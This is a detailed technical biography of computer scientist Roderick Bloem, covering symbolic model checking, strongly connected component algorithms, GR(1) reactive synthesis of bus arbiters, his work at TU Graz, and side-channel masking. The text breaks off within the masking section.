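# Roderick Bloem's career in formal verification, from Boulder to TU Graz

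## Education and doctoral work on model checking

Roderick Bloem is a Dutch computer scientist at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz) in Austria. He works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a precise statement of what it must do. He has worked on algorithms for checking hardware designs, on building circuits automatically from their requirements, on chips that resist physical attack, and on safeguards for learning agents. He is an editor of the *Handbook of Model Checking*.

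Bloem received a master's degree in computer science from Leiden University in 1996 and a doctorate from the University of Colorado Boulder in 2001. He joined TU Graz in 2002 and became a full professor there in 2008, according to the university's staff page, *Roderick Bloem*. He told Könighofer (2024), in *On the Future of Reactive Synthesis and Why Academia is like Sports*, that he arrived in Graz as a postdoc and gradually worked his way up. Tallinn University of Technology's biography, also titled *Roderick Bloem*, lists his position from 2002 to 2008 as "Assistant". None of these accounts mentions a postdoctoral post other than the one at Graz.

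Bloem's doctoral adviser was Fabio Somenzi, an electronic engineer from Turin who had been responsible for computer-aided digital design at the chipmaker SGS-Thomson before he moved to Colorado in 1989. Somenzi's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a 1995 grant supplement of $59,658 from the US National Science Foundation for joint research with Leiden. The grant may explain how Bloem, a Leiden student, came to Boulder, though the CV does not link it to him.

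### A two-client arbiter

Take an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two clients may use a shared bus. Client 1 raises a request line r1, and the arbiter answers by raising a grant line g1; r2 and g2 do the same for client 2. A state is one setting of the four lines (ignoring any internal memory), so there are at most 16 states, and a run is an infinite sequence of them. The specification, meaning the precise statement of the behaviour required, is that the arbiter never grants both clients at once and eventually answers every request. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states, has the operators G for "always" and F for "eventually":

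- G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)
- G (r1 → F g1), and the same for client 2

The first formula is a safety property, which says that something bad must never happen, so any violation shows up in a finite run. The second is a liveness property, which says that something good must eventually happen. No finite run can refute it, because the grant might still come later. In a finite model, a liveness violation is a path into a loop that the circuit can repeat forever while client 1 waits. Checking liveness therefore means looking for loops, and much of Bloem's doctoral work is about doing this efficiently.

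Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a model for violations of its specification. Each extra client adds two lines and so multiplies the number of states by four, which makes about a trillion states for 20 clients. To cope with such numbers, symbolic algorithms handle whole sets of states at once, usually as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a flowchart that tests one line at a time and merges identical branches. With 20 clients, about 22 million states have at most one grant raised, but the BDD for that set needs only 38 tests, because it only has to track from one line to the next whether a grant has already turned up.

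Symbolic algorithms mainly use two operations on such diagrams. The image operation computes all successors of a set of states, and the preimage operation computes all predecessors. Each counts as one symbolic step. Larsen, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Truly Symbolic Linear-Time Algorithm for SCC Decomposition* that researchers measure symbolic algorithms by the number of these steps because a step typically takes far longer than an elementary operation such as incrementing a counter. To check mutual exclusion, a model checker starts from the initial states, computes images until no new states appear, and looks for a state with both grants raised.

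Symbolic model checking is not guaranteed to be efficient, since most Boolean functions have decision diagrams of exponential size. Bloem, Ravi and Somenzi (1999) noted in *Efficient Decision Procedures for Model Checking of Linear Time Logic Properties* that symbolic tools had handled some models with 5,000 state variables, while others with 30 were intractable.

### Automata and hints

Bloem's dissertation was *Search Techniques and Automata for Symbolic Model Checking* (2001), and the papers he wrote with Somenzi and others from 1999 onwards cover both search techniques and automata.

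A model checker turns the negation of an LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences and accepts a sequence if some run over it visits an accepting state infinitely often. For client 1 the negation is F (r1 ∧ G ¬g1), which means that at some point a request arrives and no grant ever follows. An automaton for this formula stays in a state A, moves at some request to an accepting state B, and remains in B as long as g1 stays low. A grant sends it from B to a dead state. The checker runs this automaton alongside the arbiter, and a reachable loop through B, called a fair cycle, is a counterexample.

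Finding fair cycles in general takes nested fixpoint computations, where each iteration of an outer loop contains a complete search. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi had observed that many properties produce automata with a simpler structure, and Bloem and colleagues refined their classification into general, weak and terminal automata. In a weak automaton, the states fall into blocks, each entirely accepting or entirely non-accepting, and a run that leaves a block never returns to it. The automaton for client 1 is weak. An accepting run must eventually stay in an accepting block, so it is enough to find an infinite path through accepting states only and check that it is reachable. In a terminal automaton, a run cannot leave an accepting block, so it is enough to reach one accepting state. The negation of mutual exclusion gives a terminal automaton, so LTL model checking for that property reduces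 to reachability.

The automaton's class depends on the translation as well as the formula. For "p until q", one standard construction yields an automaton that is not weak and another yields a terminal one. *Efficient Büchi Automata from LTL Formulae*, a 2000 paper by Somenzi and Bloem, simplifies the formula before translating it and the automaton afterwards. *Minimization of Non-deterministic Büchi Automata using Bound Language Inclusion Checking*, later work from the German research centre CISPA, uses the paper's 27 test specifications as a benchmark.

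The search techniques rest on hints. A hint is a condition on the inputs or state variables that temporarily disables some transitions, for example "only client 1 makes requests". The checker computes everything reachable under the hint, then lifts it and continues from the set it already has. If τ1, …, τk are the successive search operators, with the unrestricted one last, the stages are

ρ0 = ∅, ρi = μX. ρi−1 ∨ τi(X),

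where μ denotes the least fixpoint. Every restricted operator yields no more than the unrestricted one, so no stage can overshoot, and the last stage gives exactly the set that an ordinary search would have given. The gain is in the intermediate diagrams, which a good hint can keep small, and a bug may turn up before the last hint is lifted. Kavita Ravi, another of Somenzi's doctoral students, had developed the idea with him for reachability. The 1999 paper extended it to greatest fixpoints and so to all of LTL.

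However, somebody has to supply the hints, which takes about as much understanding of the design as writing functional tests for it. Somenzi evidently saw this as a limitation, since in 2005 he and David Ward published a method for generating hints automatically.

### Components in lockstep

When an automaton is not weak, the standard way to find fair cycles is an algorithm that Allen Emerson and Chin-Laung Lei published in 1986. It starts with all states and repeatedly discards those that cannot reach an accepting state within the remaining set. In the worst case, the number of symbolic steps is quadratic in the number of states.

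The alternative is to split the graph into strongly connected components, maximal sets of states that can all reach one another. A fair cycle exists exactly when some reachable component contains a loop and an accepting state. Robert Tarjan's algorithm finds all components in linear time, but it searches depth-first, one state at a time, and so loses the advantage of BDDs. Xie and Beerel's algorithm, published in *Implicit Enumeration of Strongly Connected Components and an Application to Formal Verification* (2000), works with sets of states instead. It picks a state, computes the set of states reachable from it and the set of states that can reach it, and intersects the two. This is also quadratic in the worst case, because long searches may repeatedly yield only tiny components.

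In *An n log n Symbolic Algorithm for Strongly Connected Component Analysis* (2000), Bloem, Gabow and Somenzi removed that waste with a small change, now known as LockStep. The forward and backward searches alternate single steps. When one finishes, the other continues only inside the finished set. The nodes that both searches reach form the component, and the algorithm then repeats the process separately on the rest of the finished set and on everything outside it.

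Consider six states with the transitions a→b, b→a, b→c, c→d, d→e, e→c, e→f and f→f, and start from d:

| Round | Forward set | Backward set |
|---|---|---|
| Start | d | d |
| 1 | d, e | c, d |
| 2 | c, d, e, f | b, c, d, e |
| 3 | nothing new | a, b, c, d, e |

The forward search finishes with {c, d, e, f}. The backward search has found c, d and e inside that set, and its newest state, a, lies outside it, so the backward search can stop. The component is {c, d, e}, found in six steps. The remaining sets are {f} and {a, b}. No component can contain states from both, because any state on a loop with a forward-reachable state is also forward-reachable. These sets take two and four steps, respectively, for a total of twelve.

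The saving is clearer when the searches start from a. The backward search finishes in the second round with {a, b}, when the forward search has only reached c, and finding the component takes four steps. Completing the forward search first and then running the backward one would have taken eight.

The bound comes from attributing the steps of each split to particular states. Let S be the component and P the smaller of the two leftover parts, which has at most n/2 states. If P is the rest of the finished set, the finished search stayed inside S ∪ P. If P is the part outside the finished set, the unfinished search stayed inside S ∪ P, since it can share only the states in S with the finished set. Each round before the end adds at least one state to each search, so there are at most |S| + |P| rounds of two steps each. Completing the second search adds at most |S| steps, for a total of at most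 3|S| + 2|P|.

The analysis assigns three steps to every state in S and two to every state in P. A state receives the three steps only once, because its component then leaves the graph. It receives the two steps at most log2 n times, because the graph containing it shrinks to half its size or less each time. The total is at most n(3 + 2 log2 n) steps.

### The better bound and the faster program

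At the same conference, in Austin in November 2000, Bloem also presented evidence that an algorithm with a better complexity bound is not necessarily faster in practice. In *A Comparative Study of Symbolic Algorithms for the Computation of Fair Cycles*, Ravi, Bloem and Somenzi (2000) classified the known methods and ran representatives of each major class on a collection of real-life designs. The quadratic Emerson–Lei procedure was the fastest, but the other algorithms tended to produce shorter counterexamples, which are easier for engineers to read.

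Part of the explanation is that n is a poor guide to how many steps Emerson–Lei takes. The study bounded that number by the product of the number of fairness constraints, the diameter of the graph, and the longest path from component to component. In many designs that product is far below n². LockStep has to list components one at a time, and a design may have an enormous number of trivial ones. The step count also doesn't reflect how large the diagrams are at each step.

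In *Is There a Best Symbolic Cycle-Detection Algorithm?* (2001), Fisler, Fraer and colleagues accepted that enumerating components seemed slower in practice but disputed that Emerson–Lei should remain the only default. They objected that the comparison mixed forward with backward methods and relied mainly on running times, which do not explain why one method is faster. Their alternative, OWCTY, differs from Emerson–Lei only in that, after each outer round, it keeps removing states that have no successor in the set until every remaining state has one. On a chain of n accepting states with no loop among them, OWCTY takes on the order of n image computations, while Emerson–Lei takes on the order of n². On random graphs of 4,096 states, 90% of them accepting and with 1.2 edges per state, Emerson–Lei averaged 20.89 outer rounds and OWCTY 2.00.

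They also timed the 1999 procedure for weak and terminal automata. The running times below, in seconds, are for an Ethernet protocol in two sizes, a circuit for greatest common divisors and a floating-point multiplier:

| Design | Emerson–Lei | OWCTY | 1999 procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet, smallest | 356.6 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Ethernet, largest | stopped after 30 hours | 491.4 | 145.6 |
| Common divisor | stopped after 37 hours | 2,497.5 | 3,351.6 |
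| Multiplier | 18,345.8 | 22,457.2 | 5,565.5 |

All four cases are weak or terminal. OWCTY had its largest advantages in these classes, but Bloem's 1999 method had already made Emerson–Lei unnecessary there. On designs with several fairness constraints, which fall outside those classes, the results were much closer. OWCTY did better on most of twelve Intel tests, by a factor of about two at best. Fisler and colleagues concluded that a model checker should implement both algorithms, and their data support that better than replacing one with the other. They also pointed out that the 1999 timings leave out the time needed to determine an automaton's class, which is insignificant for simple properties but could be substantial for complicated ones.

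### Later methods

Later work improved on these results. Gentilini, Piazza and Policriti (2003), in *Computing Strongly Connected Components in a Linear Number of Symbolic Steps*, removed the logarithmic factor three years after LockStep, and *Lower Bounds for Symbolic Computation on Graphs* (2017) proves that no symbolic algorithm can do better than linear in general. However, the linear algorithm has to keep about n separate objects in memory, and Larsen and colleagues found that it was often the slowest in practice. Their own algorithm, Chain, is also linear but needs only logarithmically many objects. It was never notably slower than the standard alternatives, except on a few benchmarks where LockStep, then 23 years old, was faster. *BDD-Based Algorithm for SCC Decomposition of Edge-Coloured Graphs* also uses the lockstep idea, in an algorithm that handles a whole family of related graphs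 in one search.

Zhao and Ciardo's technique, saturation, changes the order of exploration by replacing the breadth-first search that all these algorithms share. They used it to analyse graphs with up to 10^150 components in a few seconds.

The larger change was the move from binary decision diagrams (BDDs) to satisfiability (SAT) solvers, programs that look for an assignment making a propositional formula true. Bounded model checking encodes "there is a violation within k steps" as such a formula, so the checker doesn't have to build a diagram of the reachable states. BDDs could still help the solver. In *Improving SAT-based Bounded Model Checking*, Cabodi, Nocco and Quer used them to compute a rough overestimate of the paths to a bad state and so narrow the search. In Somenzi's publications, SAT solvers are prominent from about 2004, and IC3, a method that proves safety properties through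 many small SAT queries, from 2011. Bloem had left for Graz by then. He told Könighofer that his group there began with model checking and logics, and later expanded into repairing faulty systems and synthesising correct ones.

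## Building circuits from specifications, with Jobstmann and Piterman

Unlike model checking, which starts from a finished design, reactive synthesis starts from the specification alone and constructs a system that meets it whatever the environment does. Alonzo Church posed this problem in the early 1960s, and a standard way to solve it is to treat it as a game between the system and its environment. In each clock tick of the two-client arbiter, the environment sets the request lines r1 and r2, and the system responds by setting the grant lines g1 and g2. The play goes on forever, and the system wins if the resulting run satisfies the specification.

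A strategy is a rule that chooses the grants based on the current requests and some memory of the past. A winning strategy meets the specification for every sequence of requests. If it needs only finite memory, it can be built as a circuit, with flip-flops for the memory and logic gates for the rule. If the environment can win instead, no circuit meets the specification, which is then called unrealizable. Bloem later co-wrote the chapter on such games in the *Handbook of Model Checking*.

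Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave an algorithm for LTL specifications in 1989 and proved that the worst case takes doubly exponential time. The doubly exponential function 2^(2^n) exceeds four billion at n = 5. One exponential comes from translating the formula into a Büchi automaton, as in model checking, and the other from making that automaton deterministic, which model checking doesn't require.

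A nondeterministic automaton can give the wrong result in a game. Suppose an input a starts at 1 and may drop to 0 once, permanently. The requirement "a eventually stays constant" then holds on every run, but a nondeterministic automaton for it has to guess when a has settled. If it guesses that a will stay at 1, the environment drops a to 0. If it keeps waiting, the environment leaves a at 1 and the automaton never accepts. The system therefore has no winning strategy in the game built from this automaton, even though the requirement always holds.

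### Repairing a faulty program

*Program Repair as a Game*, a 2005 paper by Barbara Jobstmann, Griesmayer and Bloem, applied games to repairing a program, a smaller task than building a whole system. Jobstmann was one of Bloem's students at Graz. The user supplies a finite-state program, the LTL specification it violates, and a suspect line, perhaps found by a diagnosis tool. The method deletes the expression on the right-hand side of that line and lets the system player choose its value each time the program reaches the line, while the environment chooses the inputs. A winning strategy gives a correct value for every situation, and the method turns these values into a new expression.

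One of their test programs runs in a loop. In each round it may take a lock, and if it does, it adds 1 to a counter. It then releases the lock if the counter isn't zero. At the end of every round it subtracts 1 from the counter, though it should do so only when it releases the lock. As written, a round without the lock leaves the counter at −1, so the next round may release a lock that the program doesn't hold. When the algorithm could replace both counter updates, its repair set the counter to 1 after locking and to 0 at the end of each round. This is correct, though a programmer would probably have moved the subtraction instead.

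A winning strategy may need memory, which would mean adding new variables throughout the program. Jobstmann, Griesmayer and Bloem therefore looked for memoryless strategies, which change only the suspect lines. They proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so they used a heuristic that keeps only the moves that are right in every relevant state of the specification automaton, then checks whether those moves still win. The method always finds a repair for invariants if the suspect lines allow one, but it may miss one for other properties.

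In a test on a simple 16-bit processor, the repair took 200 seconds, while the model checker needed 230 seconds to find that the design was faulty. Repair also needs less specification than synthesis from scratch, because the rest of the program stays the same. But a repair can violate a requirement nobody wrote down, so a designer still has to review it.

### GR(1) and the arbiter

In 2006 Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar published a way to avoid the double exponential by restricting the specification. Their class, generalized reactivity of rank 1 or GR(1), consists of formulas of the form

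(GF p1 ∧ … ∧ GF pm) → (GF q1 ∧ … ∧ GF qn),

where GF p means that p holds infinitely often. The p's are assumptions about the environment and the q's are guarantees by the system. Initial conditions and restrictions on single steps, including most safety properties, become rules of the game. The most complete account is by Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, a paper with Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar that came out in a journal in 2012.

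The arbiter's requirement G (r1 → F g1) doesn't have this form, but one extra bit fixes that. Let w1 be true while client 1 has an unanswered request. Then the requirement is equivalent to GF ¬w1, and a bit w2 does the same for client 2. To give the environment an obligation as well, add an input h that is high when the bus is ready, and forbid grants while h is low. The specification becomes

GF h → (GF ¬w1 ∧ GF ¬w2),

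with mutual exclusion and the ban on early grants as rules of the game.

Write Pre(S) for the set of states from which the system can force the next state into S, whatever the inputs. The system's winning states are the greatest solution of the following equations, one for each guarantee qj, where guarantee 1 follows guarantee n:

Zj = μY. ⋁i νX. (qj ∧ Pre(Zj+1)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬pi ∧ Pre(X))

Here ν denotes the greatest fixpoint, which a program computes by starting with all states and discarding those that fail. Yonit Kesten, Piterman and Pnueli had already published this solution of the game in 2005. Each layer has its own job:

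- X collects states from which the system can wait as long as some assumption pi stays false. If that lasts forever, the environment has broken its side of the bargain and the system wins.
- Y grows outwards from the states that satisfy qj, so that the system gets closer to its goal in finitely many moves.
- Z makes sure that after reaching qj the system can go on to the next guarantee, and so on forever.

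For client 1, the computation starts with Z2 as the set of all states and Y empty. The first round adds to Y every state in which client 1 isn't waiting or the bus isn't ready. In the remaining states, client 1 is waiting and the bus is ready. The system can reach Y from any of these in one step, because it grants client 1 if the bus is ready at the next tick, and otherwise the play is in a not-ready state, which is already in Y. The second round therefore adds all the remaining states. The same happens for client 2, so the system wins from every state.

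Without the assumption GF h, the last term of the equation disappears. The environment can then raise both requests and keep h low forever, so the fixpoint shrinks to the empty set and the specification is unrealizable.

The strategy comes from the intermediate sets. A counter records which guarantee the system is working towards. While the counter is 1, the system heads for a state in which client 1 isn't waiting, and once it gets there the counter changes to 2. The arbiter therefore takes the clients in turn, although the specification doesn't require this.

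This strategy usually permits several outputs in the same situation, but a circuit must produce only one. The extraction procedure handles one output line at a time. It computes the inputs for which the line may be 1 and those for which it may be 0. Where only one value is possible, the circuit must produce it. For all other inputs, the procedure chooses values that keep the logic small. Because the outputs can depend on one another, it then substitutes the result into the strategy before moving to the next line.

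If a specification requires only that the assumptions imply the guarantees, a system can satisfy it by making the assumptions fail. Suppose the environment must always keep an input x at 1 and make x equal to an output y infinitely often, while the system must always copy x to y and also set y to 0 infinitely often. A system that always outputs the opposite of x satisfies the implication by preventing the environment from meeting its assumption, but it breaks its own safety rule. Bloem and colleagues prefer a stricter reading, which holds the system to its safety rules for as long as the environment keeps to its own. Under that reading the example is unrealizable, which a designer would want to know.

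### Quadratic or cubic?

The 2006 paper gave a bound of N³, where N is the number of states, and many later papers repeat it. The journal version gives a bound proportional to mnN² symbolic steps. The algorithm is fundamentally the same, but Bloem and colleagues write that the earlier analysis was inaccurate and its bound too high.

The cubic figure comes from three nested loops of at most N rounds each. The improvement, based on a 1994 technique by David Long and others, reuses earlier results. As the outer set Z shrinks, the value of X at any given round of the Y loop can only shrink too, so the program can start X from its value at that round in the previous outer round instead of from all states. Over the whole computation, X then loses at most N states for each of the at most N rounds of Y, or at most N² states in total. There are also at most N² combinations of an outer and a middle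 round, each needing at least one check. The factor mn accounts for the pairs of assumptions and guarantees.

*Generalised Rabin(1) synthesis* (2010) points to another reason why GR(1) synthesis is efficient. The problem reduces to a three-colour parity game, which is played on a graph and won according to which colours recur forever. Parity games with a fixed number of colours can be solved in polynomial time.

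All of these bounds are in terms of N, which doubles with every additional Boolean signal. GR(1) removes only one of the two exponentials. It is also less expressive than LTL. For example, it can't in general express a conjunction of several conditions of the form GF p → GF q. For full LTL, Jobstmann and Bloem had implemented a method by Kupferman and Vardi in 2006, which avoids making the automaton deterministic. But according to the journal paper, tools of this kind could still handle only very small systems.

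### Anzu and two industrial designs

The Graz group turned the GR(1) method into a working tool and tried it on real hardware. In *Anzu* (2007), Jobstmann, Stefan Galler and colleagues presented a program that reads a GR(1) specification and produces a circuit in the hardware language Verilog. They credit the synthesis method to Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar. A separate 2007 case study by Bloem, Galler, Jobstmann, Piterman, Pnueli and Martin Weiglhofer dealt with a bus arbiter from the chip designer ARM. The work was part of PROSYD, a European project on designing hardware from formal properties.

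The arbiter belongs to ARM's Advanced Microcontroller Bus Architecture (AMBA). It decides which of up to 16 masters, such as processor cores, may use a shared bus, and it must not interrupt locked transfers. The group derived 4 assumptions and 11 guarantees from ARM's English-language standard. One assumption, like GF h above, is that the bus is ready infinitely often. The other design was IBM's generalized buffer, which passes data from several senders to two receivers. Its specification had 5 assumptions and 13 guarantees.

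| Design and source | Largest version | Synthesis time | Size against manual design |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM buffer, Anzu paper | 10 senders | under a minute | about 10 times larger |
| AMBA arbiter, Anzu paper | 10 masters | 6.5 hours | not given |
| AMBA arbiter, journal paper | 12 masters | 21 hours | about 100 times larger at 10 masters |

The buffer handled enough senders for practical use, since IBM's original handled only four, but the arbiter fell short of the 16 masters the standard allows. In the Anzu experiments, the tool ran out of memory beyond 10 masters. On the largest arbiter, it spent 85% of its time reordering BDDs to keep them small. By the time of the journal paper, synthesizing an arbiter for 10 masters took about an hour and a half. Deciding whether a circuit exists took a small fraction of that, and constructing the strategy took most of the rest.

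A circuit that is correct by construction is correct only with respect to its specification, and these specifications contained mistakes. Jobstmann and colleagues describe IBM's as very clear but not free of faults. ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in a preliminary version of the arbiter specification, which Bloem and colleagues take as anecdotal evidence that people without training in formal methods can read such specifications. In their experience, a faulty specification was obvious at once, because it was unrealizable or produced a circuit that behaved nonsensically, but the cause was much harder to find.

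RATSY, a successor tool from 2010, addressed this problem by letting users draw automata for their requirements and helping them debug a specification. It is partly based on work by Robert Könighofer, Georg Hofferek and Bloem that uses counterstrategies. If a specification is unrealizable, the environment has a winning strategy, and a simple one can show the user why no system would work. Bloem and Jobstmann also worked with Karin Greimel, Thomas Henzinger and others on circuits that behave reasonably even when the environment violates the assumptions made about it, whereas a plain GR(1) circuit may do anything after such a violation.

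Hadas Kress-Gazit, David Conner and others applied the method outside hardware design, using it to generate robot controllers, including ones for cars that search for a parking space.

### Can synthesis scale?

An engineer who designs an arbiter by hand does about the same work for 4 masters as for 12, and the circuit hardly grows. With Anzu, both the running time and the circuit size grew steeply with the number of masters. This is a serious objection, because an arbiter needs few changes to handle one more master.

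Some of the trouble lay in how the group had written the specification. Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010), in *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification*, rewrote it and ran the same tool. They included a signal for the type of transfer that the earlier version had left out, which made two auxiliary signals unnecessary. For the old specification, the table uses the better of the published figure and their own rerun:

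| Masters | Old time (s) | New time (s) | Old gates | New gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 982 | 182 |
| 5 | 200 | 53 | 9,033 | 920 |
| 10 | 18,789 | 630 | 45,912 | 2,825 |
| 16 | failed | 3,630 | failed | 6,056 |

With the new specification, synthesis for all 16 masters took about an hour. Godhal and colleagues also synthesized the bus's master and slave components, which had 157 and 214 gates. They considered these very small, even compared with manual designs. They advise starting with a simplified design and taking special care with "eventually" properties, which were the hardest to synthesize.

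These results address the complaint about AMBA better than the general one. Going from 2 to 16 masters still multiplied the number of gates by 33. And if rewording a specification can make synthesis thirty times faster, users need to know a lot about the algorithm, which is part of what synthesis was supposed to spare them.

Bloem's group tried to eliminate the growth. Swen Jacobs and Bloem had introduced parameterized synthesis, which constructs one component that works in a system with any number of copies of it. Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov (2014) applied it to AMBA in *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study*, giving each master its own component and arranging the components in a ring. The components pass around a single token, and only the holder may grant the bus, which guarantees mutual exclusion.

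The approach relies on cutoffs. The token carries no information, so a component can't detect how many others are in the ring. For suitable properties of one component, if a ring of two is correct, all larger rings are too. For properties relating two components, the cutoff is four. The tool fixes a number of states for the component, uses a solver to check whether a correct component of that size exists, and tries a larger size if none does. The general problem is undecidable, so this search may never end.

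For AMBA, synthesis finished within about an hour and produced a component of 14 states for the ordinary masters. Total circuit size now grows only linearly. However, the researchers had to adapt the specification by hand and split the synthesis into three stages, since the tool had found nothing in five hours without the split. Master 0, which gets the bus when nobody asks for it, needed a separate component, which they obtained only after shortening the bursts of data in the specification. The arbiter also responds more slowly, because a component has to wait for the token before it can grant a request.

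More recent work deals with data. Maderbacher's *Reactive Synthesis modulo Theories* (2024) lists limited expressiveness and large state spaces as weaknesses of synthesis with purely Boolean signals. A controller for a physical process has to handle integers or real numbers, which give it infinitely many states. In *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*, Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem extend GR(1) to infinite-state systems with an SMT solver, a program like a SAT solver that also handles arithmetic. Infinite-state synthesis is undecidable in general, so no method can succeed on every specification. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) combines infinite-state GR(1) with parameterized synthesis, using counterexamples to guide the search.

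TU Graz also lists a 2025 VMCAI paper by Bloem and three colleagues on synthesizing controllers for continuous black-box systems, which are physical systems whose inner workings are hidden. Piterman has gone beyond GR(1) too. *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano, Piterman and colleagues, 2025) deals with infinite-state games with unrestricted LTL objectives.

Bloem no longer presents synthesis as a replacement for programming. He told Könighofer in 2024 that the original idea was to write the specification and have the system more or less build itself. His group soon found that a very precise specification can be harder to write than the program, and he concedes that the synthesis tools aren't very efficient either. He now expects people to code the parts that are easy to code and use synthesis for the parts that are easier to specify. His main example is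 shielding, which adds formal guarantees to a machine learner. Another is synchronization in multithreaded programs, which people find tricky but he thinks may be easier for a synthesis tool.

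## Professorship at Graz, the Handbook of Model Checking and hardware security

Bloem began at Graz in the Institute of Software Technology, which some conference profiles still list as his affiliation. In 2008, the year he became a full professor, he moved to the Institute of Applied Information Processing and Communications (IAIK), an information security institute that Reinhard Posch had founded in 1986. IAIK welcomed him as its third professor, alongside Posch and Vincent Rijmen, who co-designed the cipher behind the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Its announcement listed his interests as reactive synthesis and fault repair and didn't mention security.

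Bloem's main partner in security research, Stefan Mangard, arrived in 2013 from the chipmaker Infineon. Mangard had co-written the first textbook on power analysis attacks and has headed the institute since October 2019, according to the institute's *We love information security*. It has been called the Institute of Information Security (ISEC) since 1 January 2025.

Bloem told Könighofer that he headed his department, Computer Science and Biomedical Engineering, from 2018 to 2023. An undated staff page still describes him as the department's head, but TU Graz now lists Gernot Müller-Putz as dean.

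### Students, a research network and a competition

Bloem's group works on functional requirements and on security. Examples in ISEC's *Team Bloem* include machine learning systems that provably have certain formal properties, and systems that withstand power measurements and deliberately injected faults. His staff page at TU Graz names 17 former students. Many went to companies that make chips or chip-design software: Karin Greimel and Johannes Winter to NXP, Andreas Griesmayer to ARM, Ronald Toegl to Infineon, and Stefan Staber and Barbara Jobstmann to Cadence. Jobstmann is also at the Swiss university EPFL. Three others, including Georg Hofferek and Robert Könighofer, joined ADB SAFEGATE, which supplies airports. Ayrat Khalimov, who worked on the ring-shaped AMBA arbiter, went to the Université Libre de Bruxelles.

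From 2011 to 2019 Bloem coordinated Rigorous Systems Engineering (RiSE), a research network that the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) paid for. It grew out of a small national community. A year earlier, formal methods researchers including Helmut Veith of TU Wien had founded an Austrian society of almost the same name, according to FORSYTE's *Helmut Veith is a founding member of the Austrian Society* (2010). IAIK's *Rigorous Systems Engineering* describes the network's goal as moving from verification after the fact to methods that help designers write correct code from the start. The network's other founding partners were Veith, Armin Biere, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Uwe Egly, Thomas Henzinger, Christoph Kirsch and Ulrich Schmid.

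The second funding period began in 2015 with a grant of 3.7 million euros. By then the members had concluded that correct function was too narrow a goal. Trust-CPS Group's *National Research Network RiSE/SHiNE* describes a shift to concurrency, probabilistic behaviour, reliability, timing and resource consumption, which are hard to get right by hand and suit rigorous methods. IST Austria's *Rigorous Systems Engineering continues to rise and shine* (2015) credits the network with making Austria a centre of excellence and lists three European Research Council grants among its members' successes. IST Austria was itself a member, and strong researchers might have won those grants without a network. The article also claims, more specifically, that RiSE made it possible to appoint Radu Grosu as a full professor at TU Wien.

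Bloem has also organized two of the field's main conferences, Computer Aided Verification (CAV) and Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design (FMCAD). With Swen Jacobs and others, he wrote the reports on the first four rounds of the reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, from 2014 to 2017. A competition runs all the tools on the same problems, so differences in how specifications are worded, which had mattered so much for the AMBA arbiter, don't distort the comparison.

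### The Handbook

Bloem edited the *Handbook of Model Checking* (2018) with Henzinger and Veith, two of his partners in RiSE, and Edmund Clarke, who had shared the 2007 Turing Award with Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis for developing model checking. Veith died in 2016, during the final editing.

The book has 32 chapters and more than 1,200 pages. The editors organized it around two challenges. The algorithmic challenge is to make model checking scale to real designs, and the chapters on binary decision diagrams, SAT solving and abstraction address it. The modelling challenge is to go beyond finite graphs and temporal logic, for example to systems with probabilities, real-time clocks or continuous physical quantities. Clarke, Henzinger and Veith wrote the introduction.

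Bloem's own chapter, *Graph games and reactive synthesis* (Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann, 2018), is a 42-page survey of the games used in synthesis. It defines games with infinite plays, gives algorithms for solving them and shows how to extract a winning strategy. It then reduces LTL synthesis to such games, first by the classical route of making an automaton deterministic and then by newer methods. Most of the chapter is about games that the system either wins or loses, but it also covers quantitative games, which give each play a value. An arbiter could then be designed for the shortest average wait, whereas an LTL specification would require only that every wait end.

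Vitus Lam, who reviewed the book for *Computing Reviews* in 2019, called it encyclopedic and thought it would mainly suit researchers and graduate students who want to master the technical core of the subject. Jeannette Wing of Columbia University recommended it to every hardware and software engineer as well. The contents fit Lam's description better, since only one chapter, by Robert Kurshan, is about bringing model checking into industrial practice. Both comments come from a selection by the publisher, Springer, that includes no criticism. The table of contents lists a chapter on security protocols but none on physical attacks or machine learning, the two subjects that Bloem says have occupied him most lately.

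### Splitting a secret

An attacker with physical access to a chip can measure its power consumption or electromagnetic radiation while it encrypts. The attacker guesses one byte of the key, predicts how the power should vary if the guess is right, and compares the prediction with the measurements. Because this works byte by byte, a 16-byte AES key takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while trying all keys would take 2^128. These attacks also work on commercial products. In their talk *Side Channel Secure Software*, Bloem, Hadžić and colleagues (2025) cite the YubiKey 5, a security key that Thomas Roche of NinjaLab attacked in 2024.

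The usual countermeasure is masking, which splits a secret value into random shares so that no single measured signal reveals it. To mask a secret bit s, the chip draws a random bit b and computes a = s ⊕ b, where ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR). Then s = a ⊕ b. Whatever s is, a and b are each 1 half of the time, so an attacker who measures only one of them learns nothing about s, however often they repeat the measurement, but a wire that carries a ⊕ b reveals s.

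The chip therefore has to compute on the shares without ever bringing them together. For some operations this is easy. To negate s, it negates a and leaves b alone. To XOR two secrets, it XORs their first shares and, separately, their second shares. AND is harder, because each share of one secret has to meet both shares of the other. A solution that Hannes Groß, Mangard and Thomas Korak published in 2016, domain-oriented masking (DOM), uses a fresh random bit m. For x = x0 ⊕ x1 and y = y0 ⊕ y1, the shares of x ∧ y are

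z0 = (m ⊕ (x0 ∧ y0)) ⊕ (x0 ∧ y1)

z1 = (m ⊕ (x1 ∧ y0)) ⊕ (x1 ∧ y1)

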